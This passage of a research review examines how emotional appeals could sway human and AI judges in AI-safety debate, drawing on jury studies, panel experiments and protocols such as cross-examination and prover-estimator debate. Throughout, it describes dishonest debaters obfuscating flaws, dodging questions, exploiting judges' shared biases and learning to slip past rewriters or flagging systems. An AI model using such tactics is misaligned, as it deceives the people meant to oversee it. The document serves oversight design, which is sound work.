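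### Telling judges to ignore something

When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the trial judge usually tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts towards the side it favoured, and a small but consistent effect remained after an instruction to disregard it.

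Emotional evidence may be harder to disregard than other kinds. Sherman and Kim (2002) cite a 1997 study by Edwards and Bryan in which emotional evidence still influenced people's judgments after they were told to disregard it, and did so more than evidence with less emotional content. Sherman and Kim argue that a liking or dislike can outlast the belief that produced it. If so, a judge may stay somewhat angry even after an opponent disproves the claim that caused the anger.

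Telling jurors to ignore information can even increase its influence. In a 1950s University of Chicago study, mock jurors learned that a defendant had insurance. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) reports that jurors who were told to ignore the insurance awarded more money than those who heard about it without any objection.

Sandberg and colleagues discuss two explanations. The first is that trying not to think about something can bring it to mind, especially when a person is also struggling to follow a complicated trial. The second is that people dislike losing the freedom to decide for themselves, so they may pay more attention to whatever the trial judge forbids. Strong warnings provoke more of this resistance than mild ones.

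Jurors may also ignore the instruction because they think the evidence is true. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a 1997 mock trial by Kassin and Sommers in which a man was accused of killing his ex-wife and a neighbour. The evidence was weak apart from an intercepted phone call in which he confessed. Jurors convicted less often when the trial judge excluded the call as unreliable than when the judge excluded it as illegally obtained. Steblay and colleagues similarly found across studies that instructions were less successful when the trial judge gave no reason or said that the evidence was illegally obtained.

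This is fairly encouraging for debate, because a misleading emotional appeal should be discounted as poor evidence, and an opponent can explain why. In the heart drug debate, the opponent could point out that about 25 patients in 100,000 would die within nine days even if the drug were harmless. A general warning to ignore emotional language gives the judge no such explanation. Telling judges to concentrate on accuracy may not be enough either. In *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts* (Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan, 1981), 288 mock jurors were shown a trial in which the judge emphasised either accuracy or the defendant's rights, and the emphasis made no difference to how they voted.

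Legal writers sometimes overstate how badly instructions fail. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, adapted from a court brief, quotes law professor David Sklansky as saying that instructions "do not work". Sklansky wrote this in a 2013 article to sum up a common belief, which he then disputed. He argues that instructions work imperfectly, which fits the small remaining effect that Steblay and colleagues found.

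Legal training helps only in some cases. In experiments that Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski published in 2005, trial judges had trouble ignoring a rape complainant's sexual history, even though they knew it was inadmissible. But they managed to ignore a confession that police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer.

### Warnings that work better

Jurors find it easier to disregard evidence when they suspect the motives of the person who introduced it. In one of two studies by Fein and colleagues, a defence lawyer objected to some testimony and questioned why the prosecutor had brought it up. Jurors then convicted about as often as those who had never heard the testimony. A trial judge could not question the prosecutor's motives without seeming biased, but a debate opponent could ask why the other side talked about the grieving daughters and gave no death rates.

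Sandberg and colleagues combined suspicion with three other techniques. They gave jurors a substantive reason to distrust the evidence, asked them to commit to disregarding anything inadmissible, and asked them to advise future jurors on how to disregard it. An experiment with all 16 combinations suggested that the four techniques worked best together. In a later simulated murder trial, jurors who received all four convicted significantly less often than those who received only the standard instruction.

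The target, however, should be the conviction rate among jurors who never heard the evidence. If a warning pushes convictions below that rate, jurors have overcorrected. In the illustrative model of debate, overcorrection can hurt the honest side. Suppose the honest side has an evidence advantage of 1, and a suspicious judge subtracts 1.5 from the log-odds of whichever side sounds emotional. If only the honest side sounds emotional, its chance of winning falls from 73% to 38%.

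Suspicion and resistance to orders may not work the same way in AI judges as in people. The critics trained by Kenton and colleagues still used persuasive language when the AI judge was told to ignore it, though the instruction may have reduced the language's effect on the verdicts.

### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

Judges can also be warned before the debate, through training. In psychological inoculation, people are taught how a manipulative technique works and shown harmless examples, so that they will recognise it later. In 2022, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short videos about five techniques, one of which was emotionally manipulative language. They ran six controlled experiments with 6,464 people and a field study with 22,632 YouTube users. The videos made people better at recognising the techniques. The YouTube users saw a video as an advertisement and answered a test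 question within a day. Their improvement was only about 5%.

The benefit may also fade. In experiments published in 2021, Maertens and colleagues tested a game in which players learn about misinformation by producing it. The game's effect lasted at least three months when the researchers tested people regularly, but was no longer statistically significant after two months when they did not. Debate judges who work every week would get regular practice, though they would need feedback on whether they had spotted real manipulation.

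Judges who recognise a technique do not necessarily reach better verdicts. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed experiments on inoculation games and found that players became more sceptical of both true and false news but no better at telling them apart. In the detective stories, judges who spotted the manipulated side chose it less often but were no more accurate. Training could still help if it taught judges to ask how much an emotional story proves, because asking this does not favour the calmer side. No published debate experiment appears to have tested such training.

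### Checklists and scoring rubrics

A checklist makes the judge answer specific questions before reaching a verdict. In the heart drug debate, the judge might have to say how many patients died, how many would have died anyway, and whether the opponent answered each point. The daughters' grief doesn't help answer any of these questions, so it should have less influence on the result.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich recommended checklists and similar aids to trial judges in 2007, but there is little direct evidence that these reduce the influence of emotion. The closest evidence concerns hindsight. Trial judges deciding whether police had good enough grounds for a search ruled much the same way whether or not they knew that the search had found evidence of a crime. The researchers suggested that detailed rules about searches had encouraged careful reasoning. But such rules don't always keep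 feelings out, since sympathy had a large effect in the lawsuit over a jail's strip searches, which also involved constitutional limits on searches.

AI judges often score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that each get a separate verdict. This separation is meant to limit the halo effect, in which one strong impression of the work influences every score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave several AI judges the same criteria for essays, chatbot replies and other texts. Some judges were ordinary language models, and two were "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. On criteria with a graded scale, the judges agreed with one another more than with human raters.

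The AI judges' mistakes also overlapped. When Jev, a decision model, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may reflect scoring conventions that the human raters followed but the rubrics left out. Even so, a shared rubric did not prevent AI judges from making the same mistakes, which is a serious problem for panels.

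### When a majority is better than one judge

Suppose that three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 71% of the time. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, they all vote the same way, and the majority is right only 60% of the time however many judges there are.

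Voting can also make a panel worse than its members. In the illustrative model, when only the dishonest side makes an emotional appeal, the honest side's chance of winning with a single judge falls from 73% to 38%. The table shows the results for three judges if the appeal sways some of them and their remaining errors are independent.

| Judges swayed by the appeal | Honest side wins the majority vote |
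|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| One | 68% |
| Two | 49% |
| All three | 32% |

If an emotional appeal sways only one judge on a panel of three, the other two can usually outvote that judge. If it sways all three, the panel does worse than one of them would alone, and adding more judges with the same weakness makes the result even worse.

Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, proposes "debate-by-jury", in which juries of people oversee debates, as a partial remedy. It helps when jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but it can amplify a bias that the jurors share, so the choice of jurors matters more than their number. A story about a dying child would probably move most people, while a story about an arrogant doctor might anger mainly those who have had a bad experience with one. A diverse jury offers more protection against the second story.

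### A test with 507 people

Carro and colleagues tested single judges and panels in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three rounds of up to 100 words each, writing at the same time so that neither had the last word. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody had built a working supersonic aircraft.

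The judges chose a statement before and after reading. Some judged alone, while others then discussed the debate with people or AI models. The researchers also calculated how panels would have voted, using the answers people gave when judging alone or before a discussion with other people.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after the debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
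| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| One judge, then asked about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

After correction for multiple tests, only the gains for a single judge in a debate, the majority vote and the weighted vote were statistically significant. Debate judges finished about 9 points more accurate than consultancy judges, but the percentages correspond to about 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other, so chance could easily explain that gap. The debate judges also started below 50%, which left them more room to improve.

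The weighted vote's accuracy rose by nearly 20 points, but most of this gain did not come from voting. Individual judges in the voting groups were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so weighted voting added only about 4 points. Before the debate, these judges were right slightly less than half the time, and the majority vote was even less accurate, as the theory predicts for judges who are more often wrong than right.

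Weighting votes by confidence also made little difference. It produced 47 correct panels out of 72, compared with 45 for a simple majority. The small gain probably came from confident judges being more reliable. Among judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right. Emotional appeals could break this link by making people feel certain. In the detective experiment, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, so weighting would have given extra influence to people who were often wrong.

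None of these topics was likely to frighten or anger anybody, so the experiment is better evidence about ignorance than about emotion.

### Do juries talk each other out of it?

The discussions barely improved accuracy in this experiment. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. The groups may have had little left to correct, since everyone had already read both sides.

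Jury research suggests that discussion can either weaken or strengthen an emotional reaction. In a 1978 experiment by Kaplan and Miller, someone involved in a mock trial behaved obnoxiously, and the jurors' irritation affected their individual judgments before they deliberated. Discussing the evidence largely removed the effect. Irritation at a lawyer's manners, for example, has nothing to do with the case, so jurors would have found it hard to defend to each other.

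Anger about the case itself can grow when people discuss it. In 2000, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman reported on about 3,000 people who deliberated in some 500 mock juries on how severely to punish companies that had injured people. Deliberation usually made juries harsher if their members began by favouring harsh punishment, and milder if they began by favouring mild punishment. Jurors who share a feeling can give each other new reasons for it.

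In a 1996 review, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer concluded that groups are not generally more or less biased than individuals. Which is more biased depends on the kind of bias, the strength of the case and how the group reaches its decision. Having debate panelists vote independently before any discussion preserves a record of who disagreed, which discussion could erase.

### Panels of AI judges

AI judges are cheaper to add than human ones, but they may add little independent judgment. Kenton and colleagues took eight votes from the same judge, which does not remove that judge's systematic errors.

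Carro and colleagues found mixed results even for single AI judges. When they were not assigned a belief, most models already knew the answers. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers told some AI judges to hold a correct belief about the topic and others to hold a false one, then formed panels of three or seven in which one side outnumbered the other by one judge. Neither simple nor weighted voting significantly improved accuracy after a debate, and seven judges did no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the group's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion.

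Judges in the minority often gave way, sometimes when they were right. In panels of three identical models, minority judges who started with the correct answer abandoned it in 25.8% of cases, while those who started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one in 17.7%. The judges who started with the correct answer were more confident before the discussion. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant after accounting for confidence, but panels of seven identical models showed the same pattern.

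| Panel | Correct minority gave up the right answer | Wrong minority adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the mixed panels, discussion moved judges towards the right answer more often than away from it. It raised accuracy in panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, the one clear gain for AI panels in the experiment. Each judge in the mixed panels was also given a different demographic background, so the benefit may have come from the backgrounds as well as from the different models. The judges were following an assigned belief, which is different from reacting to a frightening story.

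Other research gives little reason to expect much from having AI judges argue with one another. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge discuss its verdict with an AI critic and measured how often irrelevant changes, none of them emotional, altered the verdict. One model, paired with a copy of itself, kept its verdict 73% of the time when told that most people preferred a particular answer, and 69% of the time after one round of discussion. When one answer was padded with extra words, discussion lowered the figure from 74% to 65%. The instructions encouraged the critic to disagree, which may have made verdicts less stable in general. A model that read several independent judgments and then wrote its own was less biased.

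In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) used small AI models to check answers to mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time, and majority votes by three strong models added only 0.06%. Discussion among the judges lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested. But these judges could see the correct answer, so we can learn little from the experiment about disputes that a judge cannot check.

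When judges share a weakness, agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. In *When Consensus Acquits*, the political scientist Torun Dewan argues that when a powerful ruler pressures a court, unanimity can be a sign that somebody has forced the judges to agree, and that the best defence may be a rule against convicting on a unanimous vote. AI judges can be unanimous for a bad reason without anyone threatening them. A debater will win every vote if it finds an emotional appeal that works on every model, just as it will if it proves its case. To tell which happened, developers could give a second panel the same argument in calmer language.

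Experiments with fixed debaters probably make panels look safer than they would be in training. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average performance, whereas Voudouris, Witte and Akata stress the errors that a debater can deliberately steer a panel towards. A debater that needs two of three votes has reason to abandon an appeal that sways only one judge and look for one that sways two. Developers who always use the same panel give the debater thousands of debates in which to find such an appeal.

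## Which debate rules keep emotional appeals from deciding the outcome?

Developers can also change the rules of the debate rather than the judge. They can give debaters new ways to answer an emotional appeal, keep emotional material from the judge, or ask the judge a narrower question. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these rules against emotional appeals in AI debate, so the evidence comes from courtrooms, mathematical models, and debates about physics, fiction and detective puzzles.

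If a rule stops emotional appeals from winning, debaters get no reward for making them, so training should no longer teach debaters to use them. The table therefore shows only which of the other two conditions for failure each rule addresses.

| Rule | Condition it attacks | Main cost to the honest side |
|---|---|---|
| Right to reply | The opponent cannot cancel the appeal | Uses up words |
| Verified quotations | The appeal sways judges, if it rests on invented evidence | Very small if there is a source text |
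| Length limits | The appeal sways judges, if it works through repetition | Less room to explain |
| Exclusion | The appeal sways judges | Loses evidence that is both moving and relevant |
| Neutral rewriting | The appeal sways judges | Justified warnings sound mild |
| Flagging by a third AI | Both | False alarms |
| Splitting the claim | The appeal sways judges | Some true claims are hard to split |
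| Cross-examination | The opponent cannot cancel the appeal | The opponent can quote a careless answer |
| Overruling the judge | The opponent cannot cancel the appeal | A true claim can lose |

### Replying to the appeal

Most debate formats allow replies, but a debater can save a sad story for the end, when nobody can answer it. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, because earlier research suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. That treats the two sides equally, but either can still introduce a new story in the final round. In the detective debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, rebuttals could reinterpret the evidence but not add any. This rule would help, because it made debaters introduce every fact while the opponent still had a turn.

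A debater may also dodge the reply. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI in which people debated tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Dishonest debaters often ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, and steered the debate away from their weak points. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. The debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

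The researchers also noticed that honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack a compelling but misleading account than when they gave their own account. So an honest debater in the heart drug debate probably should not spend its whole reply on the grieving daughters. It could use one sentence to put the man's death in context, then return to its own evidence.

Debaters could misuse a right to object to emotional appeals. A dishonest debater might call every alarming fact manipulative, much as the generators in one training experiment accused their critics of misconduct. The rules could require anyone who objects to say which fact the appeal leaves out. A debater who could not name one would then gain little by objecting.

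It is unclear how much a good reply would help. The detective debates did not test a reply to the manipulative wording itself, and gruesome photographs seem to have made Salerno's mock jurors less responsive to a strong defence.

### Quotations and word limits

Software that checks quotations, like that used by Khan and colleagues, would expose a debater who invented a dying child. It would still mark a passage about a real dying child as genuine, even though the saddest passage in a medical file may also be the least informative.

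Barnes and colleagues used a similar device to let debaters refer back to exact earlier statements in the debate, so the judge could trust that the wording was unchanged. In the heart drug debate, this would stop one side from falsely claiming that the other had called the man's death unimportant.

The AI judge used by Kenton and colleagues had a stricter rule about outside sources. It had to reject any solution that relied on an advanced mathematical result without proving it, because the debater might have made the result up. Similarly, the rules of a debate about medicine could require the judge to ignore anecdotes without a source, though this would sometimes prevent the honest side from using a true story that it couldn't document.

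Word limits stopped the critics trained by Kenton and colleagues from winning through sheer length, but an emotional appeal can be very short. "His daughters found him on the kitchen floor, and they still ask why nobody stopped this" takes fewer than 90 characters. A reply needs more space:

"Of 100,000 such patients, about 25 would die within nine days even on a harmless drug, so one death is little evidence that the drug is harmful unless more than about 25 died in that time."

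A tight length limit, such as the 250 characters that Barnes and colleagues allowed for an argument, can favour the side with the moving story over the side that has to explain it. Barnes and colleagues also found it very difficult to refer precisely to unfamiliar concepts in so little space. Dishonest debaters exploited the ambiguity by later claiming to have meant whatever suited them.

### What courts keep from jurors

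Some courts can exclude relevant evidence that is likely to inflame jurors. In US federal courts, *Rule 403* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2013) lets a trial judge do so if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove a disputed fact. The committee that drafted the rule defined unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, "commonly, though not ...". Canadian courts can also exclude evidence that provokes an excessive emotional reaction, according to van Doorn and colleagues.

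The word "substantially" in Rule 403 favours admitting evidence. Evidence isn't unfair just because it hurts one side. *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"*, part of a legal reference work, gives the example of a confession, which damages the defendant because it proves so much.

The drafting committee advised trial judges to consider whether an instruction to the jury would be enough, and whether the party could prove the same point in another way. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) depended on the second question. Johnny Lynn Old Chief was on trial for assault with a dangerous weapon and for having a gun despite an earlier felony conviction. He offered to admit that he had such a conviction, so that jurors would not learn that it was for seriously injuring a man. The prosecutor refused and showed the jury the full record, and the jury found Old Chief guilty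 on all counts.

The Supreme Court ruled that the trial judge should have excluded the record because the admission proved the same thing with less risk of prejudice. The Court reasoned that if the rule ignored such substitutes, a party could arrange its case to create "the maximum unfair prejudice consistent with relevance". A debater trained only to win would have a strong incentive to do the same.

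The comparison with a substitute works well in the heart drug example. Suppose the story of the daughters raises the judge's log-odds that the drug is dangerous by 0.3 as evidence and by 1.5 through pity. A plain sentence about the man's death raises them by the same 0.3 as evidence but only 0.1 through pity. The story adds no evidence beyond the sentence but 1.4 more through pity, so a gatekeeper should allow only the sentence. The case for excluding the story is weaker if the question is whether the drug's risk is acceptable, because the story may then give the judge information that the sentence does not.

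In *Old Chief*, the U.S. Supreme Court also explained how excluding evidence can hurt an honest party. Prosecutors can usually refuse a defendant's offer to admit a fact, the Court stressed, because "a syllogism is not a story". A detailed account of a shooting may prove the motive as well as the cause of death. Jurors who notice a gap in the story may also hold it against the party responsible. The Court made an exception for an earlier conviction because it is a matter of legal status, separate from the events on trial. According to Patterson (1998), in an article also called *Old Chief v. United States*, the Court had never before limited prosecutors' freedom to refuse such offers.

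In a trial, the judge can exclude evidence before the jurors see it, which avoids the influence that evidence still has on jurors who are told to disregard it. To exclude emotional appeals this way, a debate would need a gatekeeper other than the judge who decides the debate. But debaters could exploit the gatekeeper too, by learning in training which upsetting facts it lets through.

### Rewriting and flagging

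A less drastic option is to have an AI system rewrite both sides' arguments in calm language before the judge reads them. Chen and Eger found that a language model can remove emotion from an argument while mostly keeping its content. If the judge sees only the calm version, the debater gains nothing by using loaded words. But the debater could still choose upsetting facts over informative ones, because a faithful rewrite keeps every fact.

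Rewriting arguments in calm language hurts the honest side most when alarm is justified. A rewriter might change "stop giving this drug today" to "consider reviewing the use of this drug", which is different advice. Debaters could check the rewritten versions of their own arguments and ask the rewriter to restore any phrase that carries information. The opponent would need a chance to object, so every debate could also involve a dispute over wording.

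Another proposal is for a third AI system to estimate how likely each statement is to exploit a human bias. Statements with a high score would either not reach the judge or reach the judge with a warning. Nobody appears to have tested this in a debate, and false alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are manipulative, and that the system flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest:

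- correct flags: 50 × 0.8 = 40
- false flags: 950 × 0.1 = 95

About 70% of the flags would be wrong. Many of the false flags might be against honest debaters with bad news to report. Debaters would also train against the system and might learn to write appeals it misses.

Developers can make it harder to tailor an appeal by telling debaters nothing about the judge. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' existing beliefs but did not disclose them to the debaters. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports manipulations that worked without being personalised, and predicts that personalisation would create more opportunities to manipulate people. Withholding information about the judge offers little protection against a story that would move almost anyone, and it also prevents an honest debater from adapting an explanation to what the judge already knows.

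### Giving the judge a smaller question

In an ordinary debate, the judge has to weigh two whole cases. Other protocols make the debaters split a claim into smaller claims until they reach one the judge can easily check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another objects that one function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to how a library (a collection of ready-made code) behaves, and then to which version of it the program uses. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

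The heart drug debate could go the same way:

1. The dishonest side claims that the drug causes fatal heart failure, and describes the man on the kitchen floor.
2. The honest side replies that patients who take the drug die no more often than expected.
3. The dishonest side says that 60 of 100,000 patients died within nine days, when only about 25 deaths were expected.
4. The honest side says that the official register lists 24 deaths.
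5. The judge looks up the number in the register.

The daughters' grief has no bearing on that number. Even if the judge is just as moved by it, it should matter much less because the evidence on the narrow question is so strong. Suppose that, in the illustrative model, the honest side's advantage in evidence is 1 on the whole question and 5 on the number in the register. An emotional appeal that reduces this advantage by 1.5 cuts the honest side's chance of winning from 73% to 38% on the whole question, but only from 99% to 97% on the narrow one.

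Barnes and colleagues wrote detailed rules for this kind of debate. Each side supports its position with two to four claims, and the other side objects to some of them. A debater can accept an objection or contest it, and a contested objection becomes the only subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate.

Under these rules, the judge concentrates on the last round but may read the earlier ones for context, so the sad story can still influence the judge. Hiding the earlier rounds would prevent that, but Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater could use the same term in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who saw only one part would not notice. For example, "deaths" might mean all deaths in one claim and only deaths from heart failure in another.

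*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a judge can sometimes decide a debate correctly after inspecting very little of the transcript. A judge who reads less would see fewer emotional appeals, provided that debaters cannot put them in the part the judge reads.

Splitting a case into smaller claims can itself mislead. Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters break problems down in the wrong way and then make claims that were each true but pointed to the wrong answer. In the heart drug debate, the dishonest side could split its case into the claims that the man took the drug, that he died nine days later, and that his daughters found him. All three are true, but together they don't show that the drug killed him.

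It may be impossible to split questions of value into questions that are easier to check. Suppose the debaters agree that the drug prevents 40 deaths among people with severe heart disease and causes 15 among people with a mild form. The judge still has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. The debaters could split this into further questions, such as whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. But that question is no easier to check, and a story about either group of patients could still sway the judge. Buhl and colleagues raise a related concern about research, where an expert's sense of which project is promising may be right but hard to defend step by step.

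### Questioning earlier copies of the opponent

Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to deal with ambiguous claims. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and quote the answer to the judge. The copies cannot communicate with one another or with the current opponent. A dishonest debater therefore risks giving inconsistent answers unless it settles the details of its story in advance, which gives the honest side something definite to attack. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from problems in PSPACE to those in NEXP, a class whose solutions may take exponential time to check.

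An emotional appeal may be consistent, since every copy of the opponent can tell the same true story about the daughters. But the honest side could ask a copy, "Would they grieve less if ordinary heart disease had killed him?" The copy would have to admit that they would not or give an absurd answer. An admission would show the judge that the grief is not evidence against the drug.

The dishonest side can use cross-examination too. The rules let a debater ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest debater phrases an answer badly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one bad answer in ten is:

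1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Showing the judge all ten answers would help, but it would also take up more of the judge's time.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is false. Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. The dishonest side claims the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest side knows that at least one range does but cannot say which, so it would lose under earlier protocols.

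Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with these obfuscated arguments:

1. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into parts.
2. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true.
3. The prover picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge the last one.

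The prover gets a larger reward for finding larger errors in the estimates. If a flaw could be in any of ten parts, the estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The prover picks a part that is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about one point. Hiding flaws therefore adds very little to the prover's reward.

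This works only if honest arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the parts have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, then for some fixed number ρ:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the debaters have agreed to accept the majority's finding. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that finding, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a single error would overturn it, so ρ is 50. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even when they are correct. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their original definition of stability.

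*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The opponent can either show that an argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick one part to dispute. Under this protocol, honest play is each side's best strategy, whatever the other does. Suppose a debater claims that two thirds of the studies are favourable when most are not. An opponent who checks one of the supposedly favourable studies at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing a false claim. If the debate has two such steps, the chance is at least one in 16, and 50 separate debates would expose the falsehood at least 96% of the time.

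A rule against sensitive arguments does not defeat a case built on one sad story. Such a case has a ρ of only 1, because there is just one claim to check, so it falls within a limit of 4. Under the same limit, the opponent could object to a story with ten links that must all be true, because its ρ is 10.

Both protocols also assume that the person who judges the last part will answer correctly. In prover-estimator debate, the possible reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, and the last reward depends on that person's judgement. With four rounds and a ρ of 4, the last possible reward is 64 times the first, so an emotional appeal that sways the person in that round would do the most damage. The protocol limits the opportunities for such an appeal, because no person judges the earlier rounds and the prover has to supply the evidence for the last step without the rest of the debate.

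*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do substantially better without using knowledge of how people reach their answers. Further progress will therefore require assumptions about how people judge, perhaps including the mistakes they make.

### Letting one debater overrule the judge

In his 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute, Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on a set of questions he chooses, as long as the set makes up no more than ε of some reference collection. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would survive that many wrong answers.

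Suppose Bob's allowance is 1% and the reference collection contains 10,000 ordinary questions, so he can overrule the judge on 100 of them. If 50 are so emotionally loaded that the judge gets them wrong, Bob can overrule the judge on all 50. If Alice steers the debate to a loaded question and wins the judge's sympathy, Bob can replace the verdict.

But training may teach Alice to steer debates toward loaded questions until they make up, say, 80% of the questions the judge decides. The result then depends on which questions the 1% refers to.

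| Questions used to measure the 1% | Share of judged questions that Bob can overrule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | At least 80% | Bob can correct every loaded verdict, but he can also defeat true claims that depend on those questions |
| Questions that trained debaters ask | 1% | Bob has to leave at least 79% of the judge's verdicts wrong |

Measuring against ordinary questions is safer, but it may prevent honest debaters from winning. It is also harder in practice, because developers may not know what a representative set of ordinary questions is, while they can always observe which questions trained debaters ask.

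A comment below the post raises another problem, using an example from computer science. The questions that matter to any one debate are usually a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so every question about the heart drug might fit within Bob's 1%. He could then overrule the judge on all of them, and Alice could never win a debate about the drug.

Bob also cannot list in advance every question on which he would overrule the judge. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. Developers would reset the copy each time and test it on a sample of 1,000 ordinary questions, where it should ask to overrule the judge about ten times at most. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal before the debate began.

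The discussion below the UK AISI post suggests two ways to set the allowance. Developers could give a sample of questions to larger teams of experts with more time and see how often the original judge was wrong. This would reveal errors caused by emotional appeals only if the experts did not react the same way as the judge. Alternatively, they could raise the allowance until debate stopped producing useful answers, then lower it slightly. That would show how large an allowance is practical, but not whether it is large enough to be safe.

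### What a safety case would need

Irving wrote the post partly to address a weakness in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. The argument makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters strategies close to the best available.
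2. Those strategies lead to correct answers.
3. The system remains about as accurate when the company uses it.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Emotional appeals threaten the second claim because the best way to win a debate might be to exploit the judge. An AI imitation of a human judge would decide the training debates, so developers would have to limit both human error and the imitation's disagreement with people. If people are wrong on 2% of the relevant questions and the imitation disagrees with them on 1%, the imitation is wrong on at most 3%.

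Developers could measure human errors with trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where they know the answers. Buhl and colleagues accept that the results may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers, and that how low the error rate has to be is unclear. They suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge, which is similar to Irving's idea. They also think the whole argument would not be strong with current techniques.

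As an extra safeguard, the company would debate each finished research paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. This works well against random mistakes. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate, and the results are independent, its chance of passing five is one in 100,000. But if an emotional appeal gets it through 90% of debates, the chance is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The sketch leaves out questions of value, so it also gives no reason to trust a debate about whether the heart drug's risk is acceptable.
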